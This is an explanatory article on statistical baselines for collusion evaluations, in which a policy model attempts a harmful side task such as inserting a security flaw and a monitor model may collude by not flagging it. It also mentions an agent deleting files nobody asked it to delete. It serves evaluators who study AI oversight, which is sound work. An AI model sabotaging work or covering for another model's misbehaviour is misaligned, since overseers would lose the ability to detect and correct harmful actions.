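# Chance baselines for joint policy-monitor failure in collusion evaluations

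## Joint failure in collusion evaluations and why it needs a baseline

A collusion evaluation tests whether two AI models, one doing a task and one checking the work, act together against the people overseeing them. Evaluators usually count the runs in which a harmful act achieves its aim and the checking model also lets it pass. Some of these joint failures happen by chance, since any checker misses things and some harmful acts work. The count is therefore hard to interpret without a baseline, which is the number of joint failures expected from chance alone.

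The question has become practical because AI models now do much of the checking. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) describe the use of one model to check another as a default instrument of AI oversight. Models grade benchmark answers, filter training data and monitor deployed systems, and they cost far less than human reviewers. Developers may use a model they do not fully trust to check another model, possibly a copy of itself. Such a checker might collude by covering for misbehaviour it should report. Rivera, Spiesberger and colleagues (2026) set out to study this risk in *Model Organisms of Collusion*.

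### One trial from start to finish

The *policy* is the model that does the task, and the *monitor* is the model that reads the policy's work and decides whether to flag it. Evaluators give the policy an ordinary job, such as writing a small program that sorts customer records, and a harmful side task, such as putting a security flaw in that program. The policy does the job and attempts the harmful task. The monitor then reads the finished work and typically gives it a suspicion score, and the work is flagged if the score passes a threshold. Each such run is a *trial*.

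The evaluators give each trial two yes-or-no scores. *Attack success* means that the harmful act achieved its aim, meaning that the flaw is present and works. A *miss* means that the monitor did not flag the trial. A trial with both is a *joint failure*. It is a failure from the overseers' point of view, since the policy's attack succeeded.

Evaluators have to score attack success without looking at the monitor's verdict. If "success" meant that the attack worked and nobody noticed, every success would be a joint failure by definition. Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, ran into a related problem in simulated committees where some members secretly pushed for a particular option. A crude rule that flagged a discussion if anyone voted for that option found nothing before the vote. Once the votes were in, it separated successful collusion from honest discussions almost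 perfectly (0.990, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing), because the evidence now included the outcome.

### Why evaluators require two failures

Either failure alone has an ordinary explanation, since AI models often fail erratically. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked the same models the same questions at least 30 times each. They found that the longer a model reasoned or acted, the more of its error came from inconsistency between attempts rather than from repeating one wrong answer. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a study of real incidents, gives the example of a coding agent that deletes files nobody asked it to delete. The agent may be pursuing its own objective, or it may have misunderstood or lost track of the instruction.

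Misses are no easier to interpret. Rivera and colleagues showed examples of sabotaged research advice to models that nobody had trained to collude, and the models approved 71–79% of the examples simply because they were difficult.

A joint failure requires both the policy and the monitor to fail, so it should happen by accident less often than either failure alone. Hospital pharmacies rely on the same reasoning when they have a second person check a dose. David U's column *Double-Checking* (2003) reprints the standard calculation. If 5% of dispensed doses contain an error and the checker overlooks 5% of errors, only 0.25% of doses, or one in 400, reach the patient with an error. Ten such cases in 400 doses would be suspicious, whereas ten dispensing errors before the check would be fewer than the expected 20. Joint failure is also the damaging outcome, because the policy has caused harm and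 the monitor has not flagged it.

The calculation assumes that the two slips are *independent*, meaning that knowing one happened doesn't change the probability of the other. Two dice are independent, for example, because a six on one leaves the chance of a six on the other at one in six.

Pharmacists' errors are less independent than rolls of dice. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, which studies medication errors, separates slips that arise in one person's head, such as a miscalculated dose, from errors caused by the surroundings, such as a badly designed label. Its *Independent Double Checks* explains that a second person will rarely repeat a colleague's miscalculation but will still be reading the same bad label. *Double-Checking* describes a pharmacist who correctly calculated an infant's dose as 0.068 mL but typed 0.68. A colleague recalculated the dose, also got 0.068, and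 then misread the entry on the screen as 0.068 because he expected to see that number.

The 5% miss rate also varies. In the studies ISMP lists, double checks caught 95% of errors in some settings and 33% of dosing errors in a simulated emergency. In another simulation, nurses whose checklist lacked a specific prompt caught 15% of wrong-patient errors.

A policy and a monitor can also share a bad label. Some tasks may leave plenty of room for a harmful act and make it hard to spot. Joint failures will then be concentrated on those tasks, whether or not the models have a common aim.

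### The four outcomes

Two yes-or-no scores allow four outcomes, and a two-by-two table holds them all. The figures below are invented, for an evaluation with 400 trials.

| | Monitor misses | Monitor flags | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Attack succeeds** | 44 (joint failure) | 116 (flagged success) | 160 |
| **Attack fails** | 36 (missed failed attack) | 204 (flagged failed attack) | 240 |
| **Total** | 80 | 320 | 400 |

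The totals along the edges are the table's *margins*. They give an attack success rate of 160 in 400, or 40%, and a miss rate of 80 in 400, or 20%. The joint failure rate is 44 in 400, or 11%. If the two failures were independent, the expected joint failure rate would be the product of the attack success and miss rates, which is 8%, or 32 trials. The *excess* is the observed joint failure rate minus this baseline, here three percentage points.

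The same gap appears in the conditional probabilities. A *conditional probability* is the probability of one event among only the cases where another event happened. The monitor missed 44 of the 160 successful attacks, so the probability of a miss given a success is 27.5%. It missed 36 of the 240 failed attacks, or 15%. If misses were independent of attack success, both figures would be 20%.

The failed attacks in the bottom row did no harm, but an evaluator needs them to interpret the 27.5%. Without them, the evaluator can't tell whether the monitor was lenient towards attacks that worked or is a poor monitor that misses a quarter of all attacks. Failed attacks can also be the larger part of the data: in Mohsin and Rahman's committees, 412 of 1,000 attempts at collusion succeeded and 588 failed, and their main results score all 1,000.

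The table excludes honest runs because a monitor can only miss a harmful act if one occurred. Evaluators still need honest runs to set the monitor's alarm threshold, since a monitor that flags everything misses nothing but is useless. They usually set a false-alarm budget, which is the share of honest runs that the monitor may wrongly flag. Mohsin and Rahman had 1,900 honest discussions, so a 1% budget allowed 19 false alarms. One of their detectors caught 86% of collusion attempts on that budget, and 70% on a 0.1% budget with a larger set of honest discussions.

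So the detector's miss rate rose from 14% to 30%, although neither the detector nor the agents had changed. In an evaluation with a 40% attack success rate, that increase would raise the joint failure rate expected by chance from 5.6% of trials to 12%. A miss rate is hard to interpret without the false-alarm rate, and two versions of an evaluation are comparable only if the monitor has the same false-alarm budget in both.

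### Judging whether an excess is more than luck

Is 44 much more than 32? Counts from a limited number of trials wobble, and statisticians have a standard vocabulary for the wobble.

The *null hypothesis* is usually the claim that the effect under study is zero. For example, in *A derivation of the optimal answer-copying index and some applications* (2014), the null hypothesis is that there is no cheating on an exam, and the method assumes that two honest answer sheets will match in places. For the table above, the null hypothesis is that attack success and misses are independent.

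A *p-value* is the probability of a result at least as far from the prediction as the one observed, if the null hypothesis and every other assumption behind the calculation were true. A standard test on the invented table gives a p-value of about 0.002, so if successes and misses were independent, about two evaluations in a thousand would show a gap at least this large.

In *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) insist on the clause about "every other assumption". A small p-value is a sign that something in the whole set of assumptions is wrong, but it doesn't show which one. The 0.002 assumes that the 400 trials are independent, which would be false if they were repeated runs of the same few tasks. Hard tasks that drive both scores could also produce a p-value just as small without any collusion. The full set of assumptions that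 defines chance is called the *null model*, and choosing it is much of the difficulty in collusion evaluations.

A p-value is also not the probability that the null hypothesis is true. The review *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* covered 55 studies and found such misreadings widespread, even among people with advanced statistical education.

A *confidence interval* is a range of values reasonably compatible with the data, if the assumptions hold. In a 95% confidence interval, the 95% describes the procedure, which over many valid uses produces intervals that contain the true value 95% of the time. For 44 joint failures in 400 trials, a rate of 11%, the 95% interval for the joint failure rate runs from about 8.3% to 14.4%. Eleven joint failures in 100 trials give the same rate, but the interval is wider, from about 6.3% to 18.6%.

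*Power* is the probability that a test detects an effect of a stated size when the effect is real. If the true rates are those in the table, a test at the usual 5% threshold would detect the excess about 86% of the time with 400 trials, but only about a third of the time with 100. Finding no excess in 100 trials is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

### Coordination and shared error

A real excess of joint failures over the chance baseline can come from coordination or from shared error. If two students hand in the same wrong answer, one may have copied from the other by arrangement, or the same teacher may have taught both the same mistake. In a collusion evaluation, *coordination* means that one model's behaviour depends on its prediction of what the other will do and serves a common aim. *Shared error* means that two models fail on the same case because they are alike, without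 either acting on a prediction of the other's behaviour.

Coordination in this sense does not require any message between the models, which makes it hard to observe. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) defines collusion as coordination towards outcomes at odds with a system's intended goal, and acknowledges that it infers collusion from behaviour rather than intent. Inferring collusion from a count of joint failures also relies on behaviour alone.

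Exam cases show how wrong a calculation can be when it ignores shared error. In *A Device To Detect Student Cheating*, Mogull noticed two students with identical grades who had missed the same 26 questions out of 100 across four exams. For each question, he squared the share of students who had got it wrong, as if the two students' errors were independent, then multiplied the 26 results together to get about 4 in 100 quintillion. He subtracted this from one and called the result the likelihood that they had cheated, which is the misreading of the p-value described above.

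The squaring is the more serious problem. The textbook case study *Using Probability to Detect Cheating* reports his critics' objection that he had treated all students as equally likely to miss a given question, whereas friends may have studied together or taken the same course at school. The two students may well have copied, but the calculation could not establish whether they had.

*Using Probability to Detect Cheating* also describes a case in which the accusation collapsed. A licensing board found that a married couple's wrong answers on a medical exam matched very often, put the odds of such a match at less than 1 in 10,000, and invalidated their tests. Observers had also seen the two whispering during one session. The trial revealed that the couple had grown up and studied together in India, where many of their shared wrong answers would have been correct, for instance on whether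 certain symptoms pointed to tuberculosis or a common cold. Their statistician showed that their answers agreed no more in the session with the whispering than in the other sessions.

That last comparison was probably more informative than any estimate of the odds, because the couple's background was the same in every session and only the suspected opportunity differed. Similarly, a *control condition* in a collusion evaluation keeps the same tasks and models but removes the motive or the means to coordinate.

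Suspicions of copying are sometimes right. *Catching Cheating Students* found strong evidence that at least 10% of the students in a university science course had copied. Studying together could not explain the matching answers, and cheating almost vanished once the university assigned seats at random and watched the room more closely.

AI models often make the same errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a question about Colombian law wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found a corresponding figure of about 60% on a general leaderboard, and a slightly higher one for two models from the same company. Gorbett and colleagues had pairs of models judge the same statements separately, and both models accepted about 13% of the false ones. These models had no shared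 goal, but they had similar training, and the same may well be true of a monitor and the policy it reviews.

An evaluator who finds 44 joint failures in 400 trials therefore needs to know what rate chance predicts for these two models on these tasks, how large an excess over that rate is meaningful, and how many trials it takes to detect an excess of that size.

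## The joint failure rate expected if the two failures are independent

The simplest prediction of chance multiplies the two failure rates. Write pA for the attack success rate and pM for the miss rate, both as shares of all trials. The *independence baseline* is then

q₀ = pA × pM

As with the pharmacist and the checker, this assumes that the monitor misses the same share of attacks whether or not they work.

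In a hypothetical evaluation with 1,000 trials, the attack succeeds in 300, the monitor misses 100, and 60 are joint failures. The other counts in the table follow by subtraction. The figures in brackets are the counts expected under independence.

| | Monitor misses | Monitor flags | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Attack succeeds** | 60 (30) | 240 (270) | 300 |
| **Attack fails** | 40 (70) | 660 (630) | 700 |
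| **Total** | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

If the failures were independent, we would expect 30 joint failures, but the evaluators observe 60. Every other cell is also off by 30, because the margins are fixed and each extra joint failure takes one case from each neighbouring cell. *A Bayesian framework for estimating the incremental value of a diagnostic test* likewise writes each cell for two medical tests as a product plus or minus one shared term. Once the margins are known, only one number in the table is free to vary, and measures of association are different ways of scaling that number.

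### From the baseline to the observed rate

An exact formula connects the baseline to the observed rate. Let A equal 1 in a trial where the attack succeeds and 0 otherwise, and let M equal 1 when the monitor misses and 0 otherwise. The average of A over all trials is pA, and the average of M is pM. The product A × M equals 1 only in a joint failure, so its average is the joint failure rate, q.

The *covariance* of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. Here that is

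cov(A, M) = q − pA·pM

which is the excess. The *correlation*, ρ, is the covariance divided by the standard deviations of both quantities, so that 0 means no association and 1 means a perfect match. Squaring a 0 or a 1 leaves it unchanged, so the variance of A (the average of its square minus the square of its average) is pA − pA², or pA(1−pA). The same goes for M. Substituting and rearranging gives

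q = pA·pM + ρ·√(pA(1−pA)·pM(1−pM))

In the example, the square root is √(0.3 × 0.7 × 0.1 × 0.9), or about 0.137. The excess is 0.03, so the correlation is 0.03/0.137, or about 0.22. The two terms of the formula contribute 3% each, which add up to the observed 6%.

The derivation assumes nothing about the two models, so the formula holds for any pair but can't be used to identify the source of a correlation. Differences in task difficulty can produce a correlation without any coordination, which is why *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) rejects any claim of excessive shared failure that ignores difficulty.

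The formula shows whether a change in joint failures comes from the failure rates or from the correlation. Gorbett and colleagues applied it to their pairs of models judging the same statements. Both models accepted 13.3% of false statements, with 9.3 percentage points coming from the product of their error rates and 4.0 from the correlation. The researchers then replaced the models' text answers with simple classifiers that read each model's internal activations, set to accept the same share of statements. The joint rate fell to 9.1%, with 5.4 points from the product and 3.7 from the correlation. Almost all of the improvement came from better accuracy, and the errors were at least as correlated as before. Joint failures could likewise fall between two versions of a collusion evaluation only because the monitor has improved.

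### The range the two rates allow

The failure rates limit the joint rate without determining it. Joint failures can't outnumber the misses or the successful attacks, so q is at most the smaller of pA and pM. If the two rates add up to more than 100%, some overlap is unavoidable. These limits are the *Fréchet bounds*:

max(0, pA + pM − 1) ≤ q ≤ min(pA, pM)

In the example, the two rates allow any joint failure rate from 0 to 10%. At 0%, the monitor would catch every successful attack, and at 10%, every attack it missed would be successful. With an attack success rate of 80% and a miss rate of 50%, at least 30% of trials would be joint failures however the models behaved.

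The upper bound is often many times the baseline. *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026) describes a system for labelling historical documents in which two models read each field and the reading is accepted if they agree. The models' error rates are about 8.7% and 4.4%, and the paper multiplies these to conclude that fewer than 1 in 250 accepted fields should contain an error. The paper states that this requires independent errors, and the models were chosen with that in mind. Without that assumption, both models could be wrong on as many as 4.4% of fields, or about 1 in 23.

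Real pairs of models can come close to the upper bound. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) ran two copies of one model on 6,000 ordinary retail and finance tasks, with the second copy working from the first one's output. The copies failed on 39.4% and 37.2% of tasks. If these failures were independent, both copies would have failed on 14.6% of tasks, but both failed on 36.3%. Some of the excess may be due to the first copy's errors carrying over into the second's work. But models that received the same task without seeing each other's output also failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

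### Measures of association

Evaluators can express the gap between the 3% baseline and the observed 6% in several ways. *Lift*, the observed joint failure rate divided by the baseline, is 2.0. The excess is three percentage points, and the correlation between the two failures is 0.22.

The *odds ratio* is the odds that the monitor misses a successful attack divided by the odds that it misses a failed one. The odds of a miss are 60 to 240, or 0.25, for successful attacks and 40 to 660, or about 0.06, for failed attacks. The odds ratio is therefore about 4.1. It would be 1 if the two failures were independent.

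The last measure is the *share of the largest possible excess*. The upper Fréchet bound is 10%, so the excess could have been at most seven points. The actual excess of three points is about 43% of that. Dividing the correlation by the highest correlation possible with these margins, about 0.51, gives the same figure.

The table compares the example with two variations. In the first, the attack succeeds twice as often, and the monitor still misses 20% of successful attacks and 5.7% of failed ones. In the second, both failures are rare, with 50 successful attacks, 20 misses and 2 joint failures in 1,000 trials.

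| | Original example | Attack succeeds twice as often | Rare failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 30% | 60% | 5% |
| Miss rate | 10% | 14.3% | 2% |
| Independence baseline | 3% | 8.6% | 0.1% |
| Joint failure rate | 6% | 12% | 0.2% |
| **Lift** | 2.0 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| **Excess** | 3.0 points | 3.4 points | 0.1 points |
| **Correlation** | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| **Odds ratio** | 4.1 | 4.1 | 2.2 |
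| **Share of largest possible excess** | 43% | 60% | 5% |

In the middle column, lift falls from 2.0 to 1.4, although the monitor handles each kind of attack the same way as before. Lift cannot exceed 1 divided by the larger of the two failure rates. That limit is 3.3 when the attack succeeds 30% of the time and 1.7 when it succeeds 60% of the time. Bhardwaj's two copies had a lift of only 2.5, even though their excess was 96% of the largest possible.

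Correlation also has an upper limit, which equals 1 only when the two margins are equal (Olivier and Bell, 2013, *Effect Sizes for 2×2 Contingency Tables*). Their example is a study of drivers overtaking a cyclist, who wore a helmet for about half of the passes. Drivers came within a metre on only 4.7% of passes, so the correlation between helmets and close passes could not have exceeded about 0.23. A correlation of 0.2 would therefore not be weak in that study. Geneticists face the same limit when they compare gene variants of different frequency, and *Windfalls and pitfalls* lists it as the first pitfall.

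The odds ratio stays at 4.1 in the middle column because multiplying a whole row or column of the table by a constant doesn't change it. Olivier and Bell recommend it for that reason, though *Factoring a 2 x 2 contingency table* notes a continuing debate over whether it is better than a ratio of plain rates. However, the odds ratio doesn't show how much harm is involved. *The quantification of Simpson's paradox and other contributions to contingency table theory* gives a table with margins of 80% and 10% and one empty cell. In a collusion evaluation, this would mean that the attack succeeds in 80% of trials, the monitor misses in 10%, and all of the misses fall on successful attacks. The odds ratio is infinite and the excess is 100% of its maximum, but the joint failure rate is only 10% against a baseline of 8%, and the correlation is 0.17.

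Empty cells are common when failures are rare. One of Bhardwaj's pairs had failure rates of 1.7% and 5.9%, and the first model never failed without the second. The pair's odds ratio was near 1,500, the highest in the study, but only because 0.5 is added to every cell by convention to avoid dividing by zero. Bhardwaj and colleagues warn against comparing it with the other odds ratios.

### The same lift at different baselines

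The original example and the rare-failure column both have a lift of 2. In 1,000 trials, that means 30 more joint failures than expected if the baseline is 3%, but only one more if it is 0.1%. At the 0.1% baseline, independent failures would produce two or more joint failures in about a quarter of 1,000-trial evaluations, and one more joint failure would raise the lift from 2 to 3.

Medical researchers know this problem from studying which diseases occur together. *A Dynamic Network Approach for the Study of Human Phenotypes* (Hidalgo, Blumm and colleagues, 2009) used the hospital records of 13 million older Americans to draw two maps of linked diseases, one based on lift (the ratio of observed to expected patients with both diseases) and the other on correlation. The lift map contained mostly uncommon illnesses and the correlation map mostly common ones. Lift overstated links between rare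 diseases, and correlation understated links between a rare disease and a common one. *Statistical methods for constructing disease comorbidity networks from longitudinal inpatient data* also found that lift becomes too large for very rare diseases, and applied a cut-off to the expected count.

An evaluator who ranked pairs of models by lift would have the same trouble, because the rarest failures would rank at the top. A lift of 2 can be important even when the baseline is small, since one extra undetected harmful act per thousand tasks could matter a great deal in a system that runs millions of them. But establishing a lift of 2 at such a small baseline takes far more than 1,000 trials.

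The choice of measure can reverse a comparison. Bhardwaj and colleagues paired one model with a weaker model from the same company and, in a separate run, with a model from a different company. The weaker model failed on 50.8% of tasks, and the other company's model failed on 36.9%. The different-company pair looks more dependent by lift (2.4 against 1.9), excess (19.1 points against 18.2) and correlation (0.82 against 0.75), but less dependent by odds ratio (107 against roughly 130) and share of the largest possible excess (84% against 94%). The difference in odds ratios was within sampling error, so the researchers concluded that the vendor made no reliable difference.

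They had preregistered a different statistic and disclose that they switched to the odds ratio after seeing the reversal. Evaluators have many such statistics to choose from. *A comparison of 71 binary similarity coefficients* (Brusco, Cradit and Steinley, 2021) sorted measures of this kind into two groups by how closely they tracked each other in simulated data. The grouping at event frequencies of 10% and 30%, as in the example, bore almost no resemblance to the one at 10% and 90%.

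For a collusion evaluation, the excess is probably the best single measure of harm, because it counts the additional undetected successes. The odds ratio is better for comparing conditions with different attack success rates. Evaluators should choose a measure before they see the results and publish all four cells so that anyone can calculate the other measures.

### Errors in calculating the product

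Evaluators can easily multiply the wrong rates. For example, they may calculate the monitor's miss rate only from successful attacks, on the grounds that failed attacks do no harm. In the example, the monitor missed 60 of 300 successful attacks, or 20%. Multiplying 30% by 20% gives a baseline of 6%, which equals the observed joint failure rate, so the calculation no longer shows any excess over the baseline.

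Multiplying the attack success rate by the monitor's miss rate among successful attacks always gives the joint failure rate, so the lift would be 1 even if the monitor had missed every successful attack. This baseline already includes any dependence between the two failures. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* describes the equivalent in medicine. If two tests are dependent, the second detects a different share of cases among people who tested positive on the first than among those who tested negative, and neither share is the second test's overall detection rate.

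Throwing out the failed attacks has the same effect, since the remaining 300 trials have a success rate of 100%, a miss rate of 20% and a joint failure rate of 20%. Throwing out only some of them distorts the lift in a way that is harder to notice. Suppose the policy gave up partway in 400 of the 660 trials with a flagged, failed attack, and the evaluator discards those trials as incomplete. Of the 600 trials left, 50% are successes and 16.7% are misses. The number of joint failures expected by chance is now 50, and the lift has dropped from 2.0 to 1.2. If the evaluator had instead lost the 40 failed attacks that the monitor missed, the lift would have risen to 3.2.

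Missing trials can do this even when no one decides to drop them. In one of Bhardwaj's comparisons, 1,365 of 2,000 runs produced no usable output, mostly because the model returned an empty response. A model that returns nothing might well have failed the task too, so the researchers treated the other 635 runs as descriptive only. A second comparison lost 99 runs, nearly all to request rate limits. Those losses had little to do with the outcome, and the researchers kept the result as usable evidence.

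In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) sensibly drew their sample of questions before running any model and logged unusable cases as excluded instead of replacing them. In a collusion evaluation, an abandoned attack should normally count as a failed one, provided that the policy attempted the harmful act and the monitor judged the result.

Scoring an attack as successful only when the monitor misses it causes an error in the opposite direction. The example would then have 60 successes instead of 300, so the baseline would be 6% × 10%, or 0.6%, and the lift would be 10. The lift would also be 10 if the evaluators had observed only the 30 joint failures expected by chance, because under this scoring rule lift always equals 1 divided by the miss rate.

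A similar confusion arises when evaluators take a joint failure rate from work that uses a different denominator. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) defines joint failure as the probability that both models are wrong given that at least one is. By that definition, the example's rate is 60 in 340, or 17.6%. Dividing this by the 3% baseline would suggest a lift of almost 6. The correct baseline is the same conditional probability under independence, which is 30 in 370, or 8.1%.

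Pooling trials with different alarm thresholds can produce more joint failures than the baseline predicts, even when the failures are independent within each batch. Suppose an evaluator runs 500 trials with a lenient threshold and 500 with a strict one, and changes the tasks in between. The attack succeeds 50% of the time and the monitor misses 18% in the first batch, compared with 10% and 2% in the second. If the failures are independent within each batch, the expected number of joint failures is 45 in the first and one in the second. The pooled rates are 30% and 10%, which give a baseline of 30 joint failures, so the 46 observed look like a lift of about 1.5. Pooling would have been harmless if the attack success rate had been the same in both batches. Where both rates differ, the evaluator should multiply the two rates within each batch to get its expected count, then add the counts.

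A miss rate from another set of attacks may not apply to the attacks under study. If a monitor misses 5% of attacks on a standard test set, an evaluator who borrows that figure gets a baseline of 1.5% and a lift of 4. Half of that lift comes from using attacks that are harder to catch. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* also points out that if researchers have only evaluated each test in isolation, they have no data on how the two depend on each other, and the simplest way to combine them is to assume independence. A collusion evaluation avoids both problems by measuring the two rates and the joint failures in the same trials.

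### Uncertainty in the baseline

Even a correctly calculated baseline is an estimate, because both rates come from a limited number of trials. The *standard error* of a rate is the typical size of its sampling error. For the attack success rate in the example, it is √(0.3 × 0.7/1,000), or about 1.4 percentage points, 4.8% of the rate. For the miss rate, it is about 0.9 points, or 9.5% of the rate.

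The relative error of the product is the square root of the sum of the squares of the two relative errors. That is about 10.6%, or 0.32 percentage points on a baseline of 3%, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2.4% to 3.6%. The two failures tend to occur together in these trials, so a sample with too many successes is likely to have too many misses as well. Allowing for this widens the interval slightly, to about 2.3% to 3.7%.

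Most of the uncertainty in the baseline comes from the rarer failure. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that all 15 models in a test were wrong on 16 of 480 questions, a rate of 3.3% with a 95% interval from 1.9% to 5.4%. If a monitor's miss rate were estimated from the same counts, and the attack success rate were known to be exactly 30%, the baseline would be 1%, with a range from about 0.6% to 1.6%. A lift of 1.5 would then be hard to distinguish from an error in the baseline.

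Bhardwaj and colleagues use a more cautious method for their own estimates. They put an exact interval around each measured rate, widen the intervals so that they all hold together with 95% confidence, and take the worst case the intervals allow. For the two rates in the example, this puts the baseline between about 2.1% and 4.1%, so the lift of 2.0 could be anywhere from about 1.5 to 2.9, before allowing for sampling error in the 60 joint failures.

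## Why models that do not coordinate still fail together

The 1,000-trial example had 60 joint failures, where the independence baseline predicted 30. Coordination could explain the excess, but so could several causes that don't require a shared goal. Some tasks may be both easy to attack and hard to check. Similar training may have given the two models the same blind spots, or the monitor may flag fewer problems in work it has just produced.

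### Hard cases produce joint failures

Software engineers worked out the theory in the 1980s. Builders of safety systems sometimes have separate teams each write a version of the same program, hoping that a mistake in one version won't appear in the others.

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed that keeping the teams apart doesn't make the failures independent. The probability that a version from a randomly chosen team fails on input x is θ(x). If the teams never communicate, one version's failure on a given input doesn't change the probability that another fails on it, so both fail with probability θ(x)². The overall rate of joint failure is the average of θ(x)² over the inputs the program will receive.

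By the definition of variance, the average of θ(x)² equals the squared mean plus the variance:

P(both fail) = (mean of θ)² + Var(θ)

The first term is the product of the two failure rates. The second is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard. Inputs nearly always differ in difficulty, so separately written versions should fail together more often than the product predicts.

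Squaring the average failure rate can greatly underestimate how often two versions fail together. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an invented example with five possible inputs. One input makes up 99% of use and never causes a failure. On the other four, the probability θ that a randomly chosen version fails is 0.1, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.3. Across all use, a randomly chosen version fails 0.58% of the time, and squaring that gives a joint failure rate of about 0.003%. The true rate is 0.37%, roughly 110 times higher.

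This happens because a failure is strong evidence that the input was hard. Before either program runs, the second version has a 0.58% chance of failing. Once the first version has failed, the input must be one of the four difficult inputs, and the second version's chance of failing rises to 64%.

### When two models find different tasks hard

A policy and a monitor have different jobs, so a single function θ can't describe both. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to versions that teams develop by different methods, with a separate difficulty function for each method. For a collusion evaluation, write a(x) for the probability that an attack succeeds on task x and m(x) for the probability that the monitor misses it. If the two failures are independent within each task, then

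joint failure rate = (mean of a) × (mean of m) + Cov(a, m)

This covariance is between the two failure rates across tasks, not between the outcomes of single trials. It is positive if the monitor tends to miss more often on tasks where attacks usually succeed. Unlike a variance, it can also be negative, which happens if the monitor tends to miss less often on those tasks. If either rate is the same on every task, the covariance is zero, however much the other varies.

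Differences between tasks can distort the baseline in the same way as pooled alarm thresholds. Suppose the 1,000 trials are split equally between two classes of task. As in the pooling example, the attack success rates are 50% and 10%, and the miss rates are 18% and 2%. The overall success and miss rates are 30% and 10% however the classes' rates are paired, but the number of joint failures expected by chance depends on the pairing.

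| | 500 trials with 50% attack success | 500 trials with 10% attack success | Total expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| **More misses where attacks succeed** | 18% missed, 45 joint failures | 2% missed, 1 joint failure | 46 |
| **More misses where attacks fail** | 2% missed, 5 joint failures | 18% missed, 9 joint failures | 14 |

In the top row, chance alone gives a joint failure rate of 4.6%. The formula gives the same rate. Each success rate is 20 percentage points from its mean and each miss rate is 8 points from its mean, so the covariance is 0.2 × 0.08 = 0.016, which adds 1.6 points to the 3% baseline. At the 4.6% rate, the 60 joint failures the evaluators observed are 1.3 times the expected number instead of twice.

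A larger difference between the classes would account for all 60 joint failures. If attacks succeeded 60% of the time in one class and the monitor missed 20% of attacks there, while in the other class no attack worked and the monitor caught every attempt, the overall rates would again be 30% and 10%. Chance would then produce 60 joint failures.

In the bottom row, the models fail together by chance only 1.4% of the time, so the independence baseline is too high and can hide coordination. Suppose coordination doubled the joint failure rate to 2.8%. The evaluators would see 28 joint failures, compare them with the 30 expected under independence, and conclude that the models had not coordinated. The correct expected count is 14, and chance would produce 28 or more joint failures in fewer than one evaluation in a thousand.

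Whether the covariance is more likely to be positive or negative depends on why the tasks differ. A large, complicated task may leave more room for a harmful act and also give the monitor more to read, which would make the covariance positive. Vague instructions could have the same effect, because they make a harmful result easier to mistake for a reasonable reading of the request.

Differences in how well the models know each subject probably have the opposite effect. In software, both failures are mistakes, so a subject that confuses everyone produces more of each. But a successful attack is a failure only for the overseers, and it takes some skill on the policy's part. The better both models know a subject, the more often the policy's attacks will work and the less often the monitor will miss them, which makes the covariance negative. The same happens if, on some tasks, only conspicuous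 acts do any damage.

An evaluation may well contain tasks of all these kinds, and it would be hard to guess the net effect in advance.

### Evidence from separately written programs

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports the first rigorous test of independence. Twenty-seven students at universities in Virginia and California each wrote a program, from the same specification, to decide whether a set of radar echoes justified launching an interceptor missile. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with each other, and accepted a program only after it passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted reference program.

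The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But on 1,255 inputs, two or more programs failed. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) gives 127 as the number expected if the programs had failed independently. The difference is about 100 standard deviations, which is too large to be chance.

The dependence varied greatly from pair to pair. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one California program failed on all of them, although at their failure rates less than one joint failure would be expected if they failed independently. Another Virginia-California pair failed together 15 times, compared with 11 expected under independence. We can therefore infer little about a particular pair from an average over many pairs of programs or models.

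The students mostly had trouble with the same parts of the problem, and they gave surprisingly similar answers when the researchers asked what had been hardest. For example, more than one student checked whether three points lay on a straight line by testing for an angle of zero, forgetting that an angle of 180 degrees also gives a straight line. But the same mistake didn't always cause failures on the same inputs. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. This mistake made each of their programs fail between 71 and 206 times, but it made more than one program fail on the same input only eight times.

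About half of the faults in Knight and Leveson's experiment involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson thought that some parts of the problem might be harder for everyone. They also suggested that compilers and tests may catch most mistakes that only one programmer makes, so the faults that remain are disproportionately shared ones. The same could happen with AI models if developers test a policy and a monitor on similar cases and fix the failures they find.

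Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. They gave the original specification to 23 models running in five agent systems and asked for the program in three languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200-test screen and were then tested on a million random inputs.

More than half of the 48 programs never failed. On 429 inputs, two or more programs were wrong, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. The difference was 29.2 standard deviations.

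Most of the joint failures came from one geometry error. The programs had to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many computed the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them, and the two differ whenever the points form an obtuse triangle. Within each programming language, 419 inputs produced joint failures, compared with 24 expected for Python, five for Rust and three for Pascal. The identical count suggests that largely the same inputs caused the failures in all three languages.

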